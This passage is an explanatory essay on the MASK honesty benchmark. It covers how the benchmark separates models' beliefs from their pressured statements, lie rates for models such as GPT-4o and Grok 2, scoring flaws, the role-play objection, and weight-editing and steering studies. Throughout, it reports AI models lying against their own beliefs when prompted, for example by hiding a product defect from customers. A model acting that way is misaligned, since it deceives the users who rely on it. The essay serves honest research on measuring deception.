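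A single neutral answer could be a guess, so Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the first. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count it as lying. Larger models passed these checks more often. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and on a sample of 150 tests the final labels agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

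The results for some of the models were as follows. The last column is the share of honest answers among those that were clearly either honest or lies:

| Model | Honest | Lies | Accurate beliefs | Honest share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 82.2% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 78.6% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 72.5% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 21.5% | 33.6% | 56% |
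| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 23.0% | 51% |

GPT-4o's beliefs were nearly as accurate as Claude's, but it lied much more often. A test of accuracy alone would have made the two look similar.

Ren and colleagues' main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by giving evasive answers or having no belief. Llama 3.2 1B scores 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73%, although Llama was honest far less often. When a reader raised this problem in the comments on a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers pointed to an appendix that leaves out the cases without a belief.

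The problem also affects their best-known finding. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The correlation with honesty was weaker when the researchers left out cases where the model had no belief. In their post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

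### Newer scores

Some later models do much better. Honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 unpublished tests, range from about 42% to 96%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72%, or 82% when it reasons first, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% with reasoning. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models it compares. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews tests of seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, but two were far more honest than their scale would predict, and these two also had some of the most accurate beliefs.

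So a capable model need not lie readily under pressure. Ren and colleagues had already suspected that the differences came mainly from design choices and later training. It is less clear how far a good honesty score carries over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public tests on 12 models that also played a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players. GPT-5 had a high honesty score but was about average as an impostor, and across the 12 models honesty scores were not significantly related to performance as an impostor. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and deceiving others in a game they agreed to play isn't ordinary dishonesty.

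### Role-play and changes of mind

An actor who says "I am the king of Scotland" isn't lying, because the audience knows it is a play. A spokesman who tells customers that a faulty product is safe is also playing a part, but he is lying, because the customers haven't agreed to any pretence. Ren and colleagues therefore left out obviously fictional scenarios. They also avoided names such as "ABC Company", which might suggest to a model that it is taking a test and nobody will be misled.

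As a check, MASK asked GPT-4o about its answers afterwards, with a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. Its reports of whether it had lied agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This makes it less likely that the labels are mostly mistakes, but it is weak evidence against role-play. An actor playing a king would also admit after the show that he isn't one. A model could also recognise that its earlier statement was false without having taken that into account when making it.

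Experiments on weights suggest that some of what a model uses to voice a character may also help it lie when told to. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) deleted different sets of weights from five small models and measured how often they lied. Llama 3.1 8B lied 60.9% of the time before any weights were deleted. Deleting weights associated with orders to lie lowered that rate by 26.7 percentage points, while deleting those associated with false statements in fiction lowered it by 51.9 points. Deleting weights associated with truthful paraphrases made almost no difference. The overlap between fiction and lying doesn't make these lies harmless pretence, since people may also use the same skills for acting and lying.

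A model's beliefs might also change under pressure. If a prompt claims that new evidence has overturned an old figure, an honest model may reasonably give the new one. Ren and colleagues excluded such prompts, but a conversation can shift both a model's answers and a truth probe's scores without offering evidence, as the conversation about chakras did with Gemma. MASK would count such a change as a lie, because it measures the belief in one conversation and the statement in another.

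If beliefs belong to threads, as Chalmers thinks, MASK compares what one subject believes with what another says. This is a smaller problem for well-documented facts than for uncertain estimates like those in the branching experiment, because MASK credits the model with a belief only if it answers consistently in several neutral conversations. The problem doesn't arise in about 27% of the tests, where the prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. The belief and the statement would then belong to the same conversation, but the researchers simply assume that the model believes the fact it was given.

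*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers some evidence that models still represent the truth under pressure. Pushing the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts the model had already learned or that were in its prompt. This general push towards honesty didn't supply the answers, so it would probably have helped less if the pressure had changed the model's beliefs.

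### Intention to deceive

A model that contradicts its own belief may not intend to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues include intention in their definition of lying but build it into the scenarios instead of testing for it. Some of their prompts ask for disinformation aimed at other people, and according to Scale Labs, around half of the prompts in that category openly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its belief. The model is then rather like a ghostwriter, who may intend only to produce the speech even though the client intends to mislead the audience.

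Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a model's false output isn't a lie because the model hasn't stated anything. Its true output couldn't be honest for the same reason, so their argument is a reason to reject the whole comparison and not just the label "lie".

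Researchers can also use a less demanding definition of intent, under which a model intends to deceive if it writes something false because of the effect this will have on the reader. Ren and colleagues have some indirect evidence that lying is related to models' preferences. They had models choose between outcomes that included honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect from a client. Models that more strongly preferred the honest acts lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 or stronger, depending on how they treated missing beliefs. But the same training could have produced both the preference and the better score without either causing the other.

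A more direct test would change only what the reader already knows. Suppose a prompt has the model work for a company whose product is faulty, and the customer asking about it has already read the engineers' report on the fault. If the model writes falsehoods to mislead people, it has little reason to write one here. If it gives this customer the same reassuring reply as everyone else, it is more likely producing the kind of text the role calls for.
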